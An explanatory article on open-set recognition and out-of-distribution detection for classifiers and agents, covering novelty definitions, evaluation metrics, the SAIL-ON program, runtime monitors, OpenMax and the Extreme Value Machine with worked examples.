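# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in agents that must handle novelty

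## What it means for a system to notice the unfamiliar

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are closely related methods for telling when an input, or a whole environment, differs from a machine-learning system's training data. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The same problem arises for agents, systems that act in an environment over time, such as game-playing programs, robots and vehicles. A system without such a method keeps applying what it learned even where that may no longer hold, usually with no outward sign of trouble.

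### The closed-world assumption

A classifier trained only on pictures of cats, dogs and horses, the example in *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019), will label a zebra as one of those three because it has no other label. The last stage of such a network, the softmax layer, turns a raw score z_i for each class i into a probability, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and these probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. The layer therefore divides the entire space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes, as *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) points out, and leaves no region for inputs that belong to none of them.

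The formula also helps explain why wrong answers often come with high confidence. Exponentials grow fast, so a modest lead in raw score becomes a large lead in probability. For example, raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the leading class a probability of about 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a network that read handwritten digits with an error rate under 2%. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% on random noise and 92% on images of typeface characters. Both averages were higher than the 86% it gave on real digits that it misread.

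This design relies on the closed-world assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe it in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). For a long time, researchers tested classifiers under a similar assumption. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues complained in *Towards Open Set Recognition* (2013) that almost all computer vision experiments used test classes known at training time.

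*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, argues that it is not enough to reject inputs the classifier is unsure about, or to add a "garbage" class to the training data. The classifier may not be unsure about an unknown input, and could confidently label a zebra as a horse. A garbage class can only include examples that somebody thought to collect.

### Neighbouring problems and their names

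Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown classes. A common small test trains a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits, then tests it on all ten. The classifier should identify the six it learned and reject the other four. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes open-set recognition from two related tasks. Novelty detection only decides whether an input is known or unknown, while open-world learning extends open-set recognition by learning the new classes from the rejected inputs.

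OOD detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A typical test treats one dataset as familiar, such as the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and another as foreign, such as the house numbers of SVHN. For classifiers, OOD detection and open-set recognition are nearly the same problem, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how each community builds its benchmarks. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, and OOD detection covers more kinds of task. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found no open-set papers at the top conferences that used models trained jointly on images and text, and concluded that OOD detection had absorbed open-set recognition.

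According to the same survey, most of this newer work relies on CLIP, an image-and-text model trained on so much material that "different from the training data" is no longer a useful definition of out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers who use CLIP therefore count an image as OOD when it matches none of the class names the user supplied, so what counts as unfamiliar depends partly on the user's choice of classes.

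Anomaly detection starts from a definition of normal and flags departures from it, without sorting the normal cases into classes. The standard example is an assembly-line camera that flags scratched parts but doesn't need to classify the good ones.

In concept drift, the correct answer changes while the inputs can look exactly as they did before. If doctors lower the blood-sugar level at which they diagnose a disease, for example, a reading between the old and new thresholds gets a different label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this concept shift and describes it as a change in p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. The distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, so a detector that examines only inputs cannot catch the change.

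Change-point detection looks for the moment at which a stream of measurements starts to behave differently. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k),

where e_t is the current measurement, ν its normal average and k a small allowance for noise. Say a robot's prediction error normally averages 1, and k is 0.5. A single reading of 2 lifts the total from 0 to 0.5, and the next normal reading brings it back to 0. If a worn bearing pushes the error to 2 for good, the total grows by 0.5 at every step and stands at 5 after ten. CUSUM suits lasting changes and does poorly on isolated blips. It's no cure-all even so. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, and CUSUM came last, no better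 than a coin toss on average across nine kinds of disturbance.

### New things, and old things that look different

A zebra shown to the cat-dog-horse classifier is a case of semantic shift, because the set of classes has changed. A horse photographed at night is a case of covariate shift. The pixels differ from anything in the training pictures, but the right label is still "horse". In the notation above, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used after dark. They also list other causes, including blurred cameras, heavier fog than the designers expected, and software that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius.

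Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, because people usually want a classifier to handle a horse at night rather than refuse it. Yang and colleagues define the detector's job as flagging inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They name medical imaging and game-playing agents whose skill does not transfer as exceptions, where refusing anything unlike the training data may be the right policy. Whether flagging the horse is an error therefore depends on the application.

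The vocabulary changes again for agents. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on detectors for agents, follows earlier work in using "sensory" for anomalies that alter only the agent's observations, such as sensor noise, and "semantic" for anomalies that alter how the environment works, such as different wind or gravity. "Semantic" in this sense does not refer to new classes.

### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes a novelty score, which is higher when the input looks less familiar, and classifies the input as novel if the score is at or above a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability. Many papers score familiarity instead, and reversing the sign turns a familiarity score into a novelty score.

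Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the simple score works better than the 91% figure suggests. The probabilities were far too high overall, but they tended to be a little lower for foreign inputs than for real digits, and a threshold works as long as the order is right. Here are ten made-up inputs for the animal classifier, sorted by score.

| Input | Truth | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | familiar | 0.05 |
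| Dog | familiar | 0.10 |
| Cat, sleeping | familiar | 0.15 |
| Horse | familiar | 0.20 |
| Zebra | novel | 0.25 |
| Dog in a coat | familiar | 0.30 |
| Fox | novel | 0.50 |
| Horse at night | familiar | 0.55 |
| Bus | novel | 0.60 |
| Teapot | novel | 0.65 |

With the threshold at 0.40, the detector flags the fox, the night-time horse, the bus and the teapot. The horse is a false alarm, because it is familiar but was flagged as novel. The detector also misses the zebra, accepting a novel animal as familiar. Raising the threshold to 0.58 removes the false alarm but adds the fox to the misses. Lowering it to 0.22 eliminates the misses but produces two false alarms, the horse and the dog in its coat, and no threshold gets all ten right.

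AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ordering without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, and *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on flaws in OOD benchmarks, specifies that a tie counts as half. Four novel and six familiar inputs make 24 pairs, of which 21 are ordered correctly. In the other three, the zebra scores below the dog in the coat and the night-time horse, and the fox scores below the night-time horse. AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

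FPR95 does fix a threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and measures the share of novel inputs that the detector also accepts. With only six familiar inputs, 95% has to mean all six, so the threshold sits just above the night-time horse's 0.55. The detector then accepts the zebra and the fox as familiar, so FPR95 is 2 out of 4, or 50%, even though the detector orders most pairs correctly.

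The "FPR" in this measure's name stands for "false positive rate". In the OOD literature, "positive" usually means familiar, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector missed, not the false alarm most people would expect. Even the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which defines the measure correctly, describes it as a propensity for "false alarms". Mittag and colleagues treat the anomaly as the positive case, so their similarly named figure is a false-alarm rate. For the ten animals, their version is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones, which is 2 out of 6, or 33%. AUROC doesn't have this problem, since swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged. In the evaluations of DARPA's SAIL-ON program, a false positive is also a false alarm, in which an agent reports novelty before there is any. Anyone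 comparing the two literatures has to check which case each treats as positive.

### The SAIL-ON program

Much of the evidence on agents comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023. In the launch announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (DARPA, 2019), program manager Ted Senator asked readers to imagine the rules of chess changing in the middle of a game. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) lists three goals: to develop scientific principles for characterizing novelty, to build systems that act well in open worlds, and to demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains. The program defined novelty as a sudden, unannounced and lasting change that violates the assumptions of an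 agent or its designer, and eventually sorted such changes into eight types. DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups so that designers could not prepare for particular changes. Some domains were interactive: the games Angry Birds, Minecraft and Monopoly, the first-person shooter ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Others were perceptual, meaning that the system recognized images or human activities and had no influence on what came next.

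### Why agents have it harder

Holder and colleagues list the gap between interactive and perceptual domains as one of the program's main lessons. An agent in a game can look for information, which an image classifier can't, but the agent is worse off in most other respects.

An agent's inputs come in sequence, and the sequence can be abnormal even when each input looks normal alone. In the spacecraft experiments of Mittag and colleagues, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 when noise was added to the sensors, but only 0.697 when the sensor readings were delayed by a few steps. The delay was harder to detect because a normal flight would produce every one of the delayed readings, just at a different time.

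What the agent observes also depends on what it does. When the experimenters exaggerated all the craft's movements, the best detector scored 0.927. When they exaggerated them only while the agent fired its main engine, it scored 0.636. The second fault appears only when the agent fires that engine, so an agent that rarely did so would gather hardly any evidence of it. These figures come from one game and one trained agent, with twenty disturbed runs per fault, so the difference between the scores matters more than their exact values.

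Testing on sequences can also make a detector look better than it is. Scores tend to drift over a run even when nothing is wrong, for instance because prediction gets harder near landing. If the late, disturbed part of a run is compared with its early, clean part, this drift looks like detection. The remedy is to compare the same step across runs, such as step 300 of the disturbed run with step 300 of a clean run with the same random seed. In the spacecraft experiments, this correction lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew's *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up, covered six environments and fifteen detectors. When it applied the uncorrected comparison to completely clean runs, eight of the fifteen detectors falsely detected a change.

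In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues also found that knowing an agent's actions gives a detector a small but real improvement, at least for the four kinds of disturbance in their main test. Many had expected a large gain, since an agent's actions shape its observations. A pilot with a single trained agent and the uncorrected comparison put the gain at 0.09 AUROC. With ten trained agents per environment and the correction in place, the gain was 0.010, and alarms came six steps sooner.

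Other changes affect neither the objects nor the sensors. One of Senator's examples was a chess game in which the goal is to capture all the opponent's pawns instead of to checkmate. The pieces look and move the same way, and most positions on the board would be unremarkable. A detector that scored positions one at a time would have little evidence of the change, because the evidence is in the opponent's unusual pursuit of pawns and in who wins.

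## Deciding what counts as novel for a given agent

Designers have to decide first what a novelty detector should find, because misses and false alarms can only be defined relative to that target. Suppose a chess agent's opponent starts taking longer over each move, but the agent still wins as often as before. A detector that doesn't flag this has missed a novelty if it was built to find any change in the opponent's behavior, but it is correct if it was built to find only changes that affect the agent's results.

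### Novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent

To address inconsistent definitions of novelty, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) proposed a general framework in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They distinguish the state of the world, w, from the observation x = P(w) that reaches the agent, where P stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent. In CartPole, the world state includes gravity, the length of the pole and the force of a push. The agent receives only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

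To decide whether a state w′ is novel, the framework compares it with E, the set of all world states the agent has encountered so far. A dissimilarity function D_w gives each pair of states a number, zero or higher. The state w′ is a world novelty if even the closest past state is further away than a threshold δ_w:

min over w in E of D_w(w, w′) > δ_w.

Observation novelty is defined the same way, with a function D_o and a threshold δ_o applied to the states as they appear through P. Agent novelty occurs when the agent itself either cannot match an observation to any of its internal states or assigns the observation to a state reserved for novel inputs.

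These verdicts can differ. Repainting the cart changes the world but not the agent's four numbers. Boult and colleagues call this sort of change imperceptible, and give the example of a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that never affects the first. No detector that works from those four numbers could find such a change, so counting it as a miss would penalize the detector for the limits of the sensors. The opposite case is a faux novelty, where the observation looks new or the agent raises an alarm although nothing in the world is new.

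What counts as novel depends heavily on the choice of dissimilarity function. For CartPole, Boult and colleagues use prediction error. They run the best agent for the old world in the new one. At each step, they compare where the old physics would have taken the cart and pole with where the new physics takes them, given the same starting point and the same push, and they average the squared differences. Two runs in the same world therefore have zero dissimilarity however they start. If the new world adds a steady sideways force on the cart, dissimilarity increases with the strength of the force. Plain distance between states would treat a different starting position as a new world, and would also change with the units of measurement.

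A second set of functions measures harm. Regret is the loss from the action an agent took minus the loss from the best action it could have taken. To see which changes cause regret, Boult and colleagues tested an agent that balances a pole by simulating a push to the left and a push to the right, then picking the one with the better result. They changed the physics of the world but not of the agent's simulation. To their surprise, reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push force did not hurt its performance. A sideways force did, because it changes which way the agent should push. An agent that only has to balance the pole can therefore ignore a change in push force, even though the change is real and observable.

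World regret and observation regret can also differ. For example, an invisible pendulum might hang above the pole and sometimes hit it. Someone who could see the pendulum could choose a better push, but no agent could work it out from the four numbers it observes, so world regret would be high and observation regret low. Boult and colleagues warn that evaluations need to avoid such cases or allow for them in the metrics, since otherwise an agent loses points for a decision it could not have improved.

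### Novelty relative to what an agent knows

Boult and colleagues define novelty relative to everything the agent has encountered, whether or not the agent remembers it. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024) define it relative to what the agent knows. In their example, a mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but familiar to the doctor who uses it. Formally, an agent has some means of inference and a store of knowledge K, which consists of explicit facts, rules and the weights of its neural networks. An aspect of the environment, represented as ν, is novel if the agent cannot derive ν from K (K ⊬ ν).

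This works well for facts and rules, where a theorem prover can determine what follows from them. It is less clear what it means to derive an image from a network's weights. In practice, someone still has to choose a score and a threshold for images.

Goel and colleagues sort novelties by their effect on the agent's plans. Their agent has to craft a pogo stick in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. It breaks trees into logs, turns logs into planks and sticks, mines diamonds and trades with other characters. In one case, a new character called the supplier appears.

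The supplier is a prohibitive novelty if none of the agent's existing plans can still produce a pogo stick, but a plan that takes the supplier into account can. This would happen if the supplier became the only source of an ingredient. The supplier is a beneficial novelty if the old plans still work but dealing with the supplier takes fewer steps. It is a nuisance if knowing about it never yields a shorter plan than the agent already had.

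An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail. *NovelGym* (2024), a testbed for agents in a similar grid world, includes a fence that the agent must break before it can reach an oak log. Chopping the tree as usual will fail, but an agent that can trade for wood may not need the tree. The same fence could therefore be prohibitive for one agent and a nuisance for another.

"Nuisance" has several meanings in this literature. Boult and colleagues use it only for cases like the pendulum, where the two kinds of regret disagree, and call a harmless change "managed". *NovelGym* requires that the change affect neither the task nor the agent's representation of the world, so a supplier who stands in plain view and does nothing would not count. Below, a nuisance novelty is a real change in the world that does not affect how well the agent does its task.

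Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) also understand it this way in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, although they cite the Boult framework for the term. They imagine an agent that expects missiles to have a range of at most 50 km and encounters one that flies 51 km. An agent with no notion of small variations would have to call this novel, but the extra kilometre would probably not affect the mission. A larger increase matters a great deal. In their simulated scenario, an agent sends a fighter jet past two missile launchers to destroy an ammunition store. When the launchers' range grows, the jet is shot down, and the agent keeps sending more aircraft, which are shot down too.

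A nuisance and a disaster can differ only in size, so evaluators also have to decide how large a change must be before they label it novel. Chadwick and colleagues proposed drawing missile ranges for easy, medium and hard tests from normal distributions centred on 50, 55 and 60 km. If the agent already expects 50 km, half of the "easy" missiles would fly no further than expected. An agent that raised no alarm at those missiles would be marked as having missed a novelty, even though its response was reasonable.

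### SAIL-ON's eight types

SAIL-ON's novelty hierarchy classifies a change by the part of the world it affects. An early version, which Langley (2019) reports in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, had nine types in a tentative order of difficulty. The final version has eight, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess.

| Category | Type | What changes | Chess example |
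|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Things with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
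| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing side's piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements that do not depend on particular entities | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | What other agents aim for | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

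The boundaries between categories are loose. Chadwick and colleagues list a missile launcher that becomes mobile under "actions", and one that becomes mobile and closes in on the jet under "interactions". They caution that a higher place in the hierarchy does not make a change harder to detect or handle. Langley had suggested that agents would recover more easily from new objects and attributes than from new interactions and capabilities. By the end of the program, Holder and colleagues saw no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so heavily on the agent.

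The hierarchy also doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Langley limits the problem to sudden changes that degrade performance, and Holder and colleagues characterize open-world AI in the same way. The table includes the slow chess opponent, but under both definitions it counts only if the delay makes the agent lose games. An evaluator who takes test cases from the table will therefore include some changes that a detector built for Langley's problem should ignore.

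### Flagging every change or only those that cause errors

One answer is to flag mistakes instead of novelty. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for this approach in monitors, components that check a neural network in use and reject unsafe predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and want a monitor to reject everything outside that scope. They call this out-of-model-scope detection.

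They argue in part that nobody can say exactly where a training distribution ends. When they brightened the photographs of CIFAR-10 by increasing amounts, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. There is no obvious step at which the pictures become OOD, but it is usually much easier to tell whether the classifier got a picture right.

They also point out that a classifier can be right about OOD inputs and wrong about in-distribution ones. It may classify a brightened photograph correctly, so rejecting that photograph would discard a correct answer. It may also misclassify an ordinary photograph of a kind it trained on, and even a perfect OOD detector would not catch that error.

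To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine foreign sets. Three of the nine contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered to fool the network. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. The researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector by telling it whether each image was familiar or foreign. The detector did best on unknown classes, but even there it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It did worse on the altered pictures and the attacks, where it also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

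The 7% depends heavily on how many images of unknown classes are in the test. A classifier that errs on 6.3% of familiar images, like the one in the brightness example, makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test also includes 10,000 images of unknown classes, the classifier gets all of those wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If it includes only 100, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Where novelty is rare, most mistakes happen on familiar material, so the argument for watching errors is stronger than it appears from the published figure.

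Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the target was errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the network's internal values on training data, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. A designer who picked a monitor from an OOD leaderboard could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. Some later work has adopted their target of catching errors, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds.

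Three of the same researchers later came to support using several targets together. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's design range. The second, an OOD monitor, looks for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges in the image. The third, an error monitor, compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections. Without any monitor, the network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The percentages below are also shares of all the images.

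| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors, which is the best reason to keep all three. But together they found only about half of the errors and needlessly discarded nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues themselves consider that not good enough for a safety-critical system.

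The error monitor was the most efficient on these ordinary images, but it fell behind when the experimenters corrupted them. With the mildest level of random noise, the network erred on 31.9% of images, and the error monitor caught an eighth of those errors. The OOD monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected practically every image, including the roughly 68% that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues defend this as an acceptable precaution while corrupted images are rare. They suggest the error monitor did badly because it relies on the internal workings of the network it is checking, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too.

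Errors are harder to identify for agents than Guérin and colleagues' argument implies. An image has a correct label, so an evaluator can mark each answer immediately. A single push of the cart or move in chess is rarely right or wrong by itself, and any harm it does may appear only many steps later. Boult and colleagues note that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state in advance and that regret is assigned after the fact.

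They also advise caution in deciding beforehand what matters to a task, since a new state of the world may affect it in unpredictable ways. This supports the main reply to the error-based view, that a change that is harmless now may matter for a later task. In CartPole, for example, the stronger push does no damage while the agent only has to balance the pole. If the next task is to stop the cart on a mark, an agent that still assumes the old force may overshoot, and a detector tuned to errors will not have flagged the change.

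Flagging everything isn't workable either. In the pogo-stick world, every new arrangement of trees creates spatial relationships that the agent has never met, and each could count as novel if Goel and colleagues' definition is read literally. As a compromise, they let the agent notice a change, carry on with its task and investigate later. It explores at once only if the change endangers the task or is very conspicuous. A designer can then test both whether the agent records the changes it should and whether it stops for the smaller set that should interrupt it.

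## Building a classifier that can reject unknown classes

Most image classifiers need to detect inputs from unknown classes so that, for example, a classifier trained on horses but not zebras doesn't label a zebra a horse. Researchers first treated this as a geometry problem. A classifier turns each input into a list of numbers called features, which locate the input as a point in a space, and each label covers a region of that space. The classifier labels the zebra a horse because the region for horses extends well beyond the horses in the training data.

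### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a measure of this excess in 2013. They call the space far from known data open space, and define open space risk as the share of a class's region that lies in it:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the class's training examples.

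Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, on which the training dogs lie between 2 and 4 and the training frogs between −4 and −2. A support vector machine (SVM), which puts its boundary as far as possible from both classes, separates them at 0 and labels everything above 0 a dog. Let S run from −100 to 100, and count anything within 1 unit of the training dogs as near. The dog label covers 100 units, only 4 of which are near the training dogs, so the open space risk is 96/100, or 0.96. A second boundary at 6 would limit the dog label to the 6 units between 0 and 6. Only 2 of those are open, so the risk would fall to 2/6, or about 0.33.

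Scheirer and colleagues' own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary of this kind. But with more than one feature, the slab between the two planes still extends sideways without limit.

The ratio needs no examples of unknown classes, since it penalizes labels assigned far from the training data. A classifier could keep it low by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimize R_O plus a multiple of the error on the training data. They offer the ratio as one possible definition of R_O. It doesn't specify how far from the data open space begins, or whether to measure distance between pixels or between features.

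A softmax network has the same problem as the SVM. Its last layer computes each raw score as a weighted sum of features, so doubling every feature doubles every score, apart from a constant. Doubling the raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 from the earlier example raises the leading class's probability from 94% to 99.7%. This probability keeps rising as the input moves away from the training data in that direction, so a threshold on it does not bound the region.

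### Extreme value theory and the Weibull curve

To close off the region, a designer has to decide where a class ends. The typical distance between training images doesn't help much, because the edge depends on unusual images, and any dataset has few of them. Extreme value theory (EVT), the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives a formula for the shape of that edge.

Take one training horse and n images of other classes, and ask how far away the nearest of them is. Suppose that for small distances d, the share of such images within d of the horse is about c·d^κ. One image lies further away than d with probability 1 − c·d^κ. If the images are independent, all n do so with probability

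(1 − c·d^κ)^n ≈ exp(−n·c·d^κ) = exp(−(d/λ)^κ), where λ = (n·c)^(−1/κ).

This is the Weibull distribution, with scale λ and shape κ. The derivation uses only the distribution of distances near zero, so the rest of the distribution can take any form.

The general result is the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) compares to the central limit theorem. The theorem concerns the largest of many independent values from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a stable shape after suitable shifting and rescaling, that shape belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull family. Only the reversed Weibull has an upper limit. Distances cannot fall below zero, so their negatives have an upper limit of zero, and Rudd and colleagues conclude that the smallest distance follows a Weibull distribution.

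The theorem assumes many independent values from one well-behaved distribution. Training images come in clumps, one per class, so independence is doubtful. The theorem also describes the smallest value in each of many samples, whereas a designer has one training set. In practice, people fit the curve to the τ smallest distances in that set, where τ is called the tail size. The fit depends on a handful of images if τ is too small, and if τ is too large, it includes distances from the bulk of the distribution and so depends on the bulk's shape.

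### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used a Weibull fit to add an "unknown" output to a trained neural network. Their method, OpenMax, works on the activation vector, the list of raw scores the network gives an image. An image of a hammerhead shark typically gets high scores for hammerheads, other sharks and large fish, and low scores for baseballs. An image of something unknown may get a high hammerhead score without the other scores fitting that pattern.

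OpenMax needs two steps of preparation for each class, and four more for each new image.

1. Average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. This is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The fitted curve F(d) is the probability that an image at distance d is an outlier. It is close to 0 at ordinary distances and approaches 1 far away.
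3. For a new image, rank the classes by raw score v_i and find the distance d_i from the image to the mean of each of the top α classes.
4. Multiply the raw score of the class at rank i by ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α)·F_i(d_i), so that a distant class loses more of its score.
5. Add up everything removed in this way, Σ v_i(1 − ω_i), and make it the raw score of the unknown output.
6. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first, or if the leading probability is below a threshold.

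(The algorithm as printed has 1 − F where step 4 has F, which would penalize images for being close to the mean. The formula above follows the paper's prose.)

Suppose a zebra gets raw scores of 5 for horse, 2 for dog and 1 for cat, α is 3, and F is 0.9 for both horse and dog. The horse score falls to 2.0, the dog score falls to 1.4, and the cat score stays at 1. The unknown output gets the 3.6 removed from the horse and dog scores. Softmax then gives "unknown" 72% and "horse" 15%, whereas the original network gave "horse" 94%. For a real horse with the same raw scores but an F of 0.1 for horse, "horse" gets 92%.

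The argument about the smallest distances doesn't cover step 2, which uses the largest. For the largest values, the theorem gives the mirror image of a Weibull curve if there is an upper limit, and can give a different family of curves if there isn't. Bendale and Boult rely on earlier work that found Weibull shapes in recognition scores, so a Weibull curve is a reasonable choice, but the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee that it fits.

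They tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network that correctly classified about 57% of images from the 1,000 ImageNet photo classes. The test set had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, synthetic pictures that mean nothing to people but networks label with near certainty. With a tail size of 20 and an α of 10, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the test set. Half of the images that should have been rejected were fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting, so the 4.3% doesn't show how much OpenMax improved on softmax for ordinary unknown classes. OpenMax often accepted unknown classes that closely resembled known ones, such as another kind of shark.

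Bendale and Boult also proved that a threshold on OpenMax limits open space risk, which softmax does not. This proof turned out to matter less than it seemed. Jafarzadeh and colleagues, including Boult, later pointed out that inputs such as pixels have a limited range, so a network with normalized features can only produce features in a limited region, and almost any algorithm can then claim limited open space risk. They consider overlap between the features of known and unknown classes at least as serious a problem. If a zebra's features fall among those of horses, rejecting inputs with features far from the known classes won't catch it. In *Learning and the Unknown*, several of the same researchers had already judged existing methods insufficient for deep networks, despite their proofs.

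### The Extreme Value Machine

OpenMax sets the boundary of a class by how far the class's own images are from their mean. The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues instead sets a separate boundary around each training point, based on how close other classes are to that point.

For a training point x_i, the algorithm finds the τ nearest points of other classes and halves their distances. Each half-distance marks where the boundary would run if it lay midway between the two points. The algorithm then fits a Weibull distribution to the half-distances, which gives the point its own λ and κ. A new input at distance d from x_i gets the inclusion probability

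Ψ = exp(−(d/λ)^κ),

the estimated chance that the boundary lies further out than d. The score for a class is the highest inclusion probability among its points. If the best class reaches a threshold, the input gets that label, and otherwise the EVM rejects it as unknown.

With λ = 2 and κ = 3, inclusion is 0.88 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.03 at distance 3. A threshold of 0.5 puts the boundary at λ·(ln 2)^(1/κ), or about 1.77.

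The tail size can move this boundary a long way. Suppose the tail consists of four half-distances: 1.5, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4. With κ fixed at 3 for simplicity, the best-fitting λ is the cube root of the average of their cubes, or 2.0. Adding four more half-distances, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.5, raises λ to 2.71 and moves the boundary out to 2.40. An input at distance 2 was unknown under the four-value tail, but under the eight-value tail its inclusion is 0.67 and the EVM accepts it.

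In OpenMax, by contrast, a larger tail brings smaller distances into the fit and pulls the boundary inwards. Bendale and Boult found that larger tails made the network reject more unknown images but also more known ones, and that overall performance dropped beyond a tail size of 20.

Storing a curve for every training point takes a lot of memory, so the EVM discards redundant points. A point is redundant if another point of its class already includes it with a probability of at least 0.5. A greedy procedure repeatedly picks the point that covers the most others, until every point in the class is covered. The points it picks are the "extreme vectors" that give the method its name. After training on 50 ImageNet classes, the EVM still kept 16,309 of 64,817 points, or more than 300 per class. It can discard more, but accuracy may fall. On a dataset of letters, keeping a tenth of the points lowered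 accuracy from 96% to 92%.

Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that EVT offers "no principled means" of choosing the tail size. They hid some of the known classes during training and chose the size that worked best when those classes appeared. This gave 75 for the letters and 33,998 for ImageNet, about half of the first batch of training points. They suggest that a class has many more edges in a space of 4,096 features than in the 16 of the letter data, which may be why such a long tail worked. But half of a dataset is far more than its extreme end, so the theorem gives little support to a curve fitted to it.

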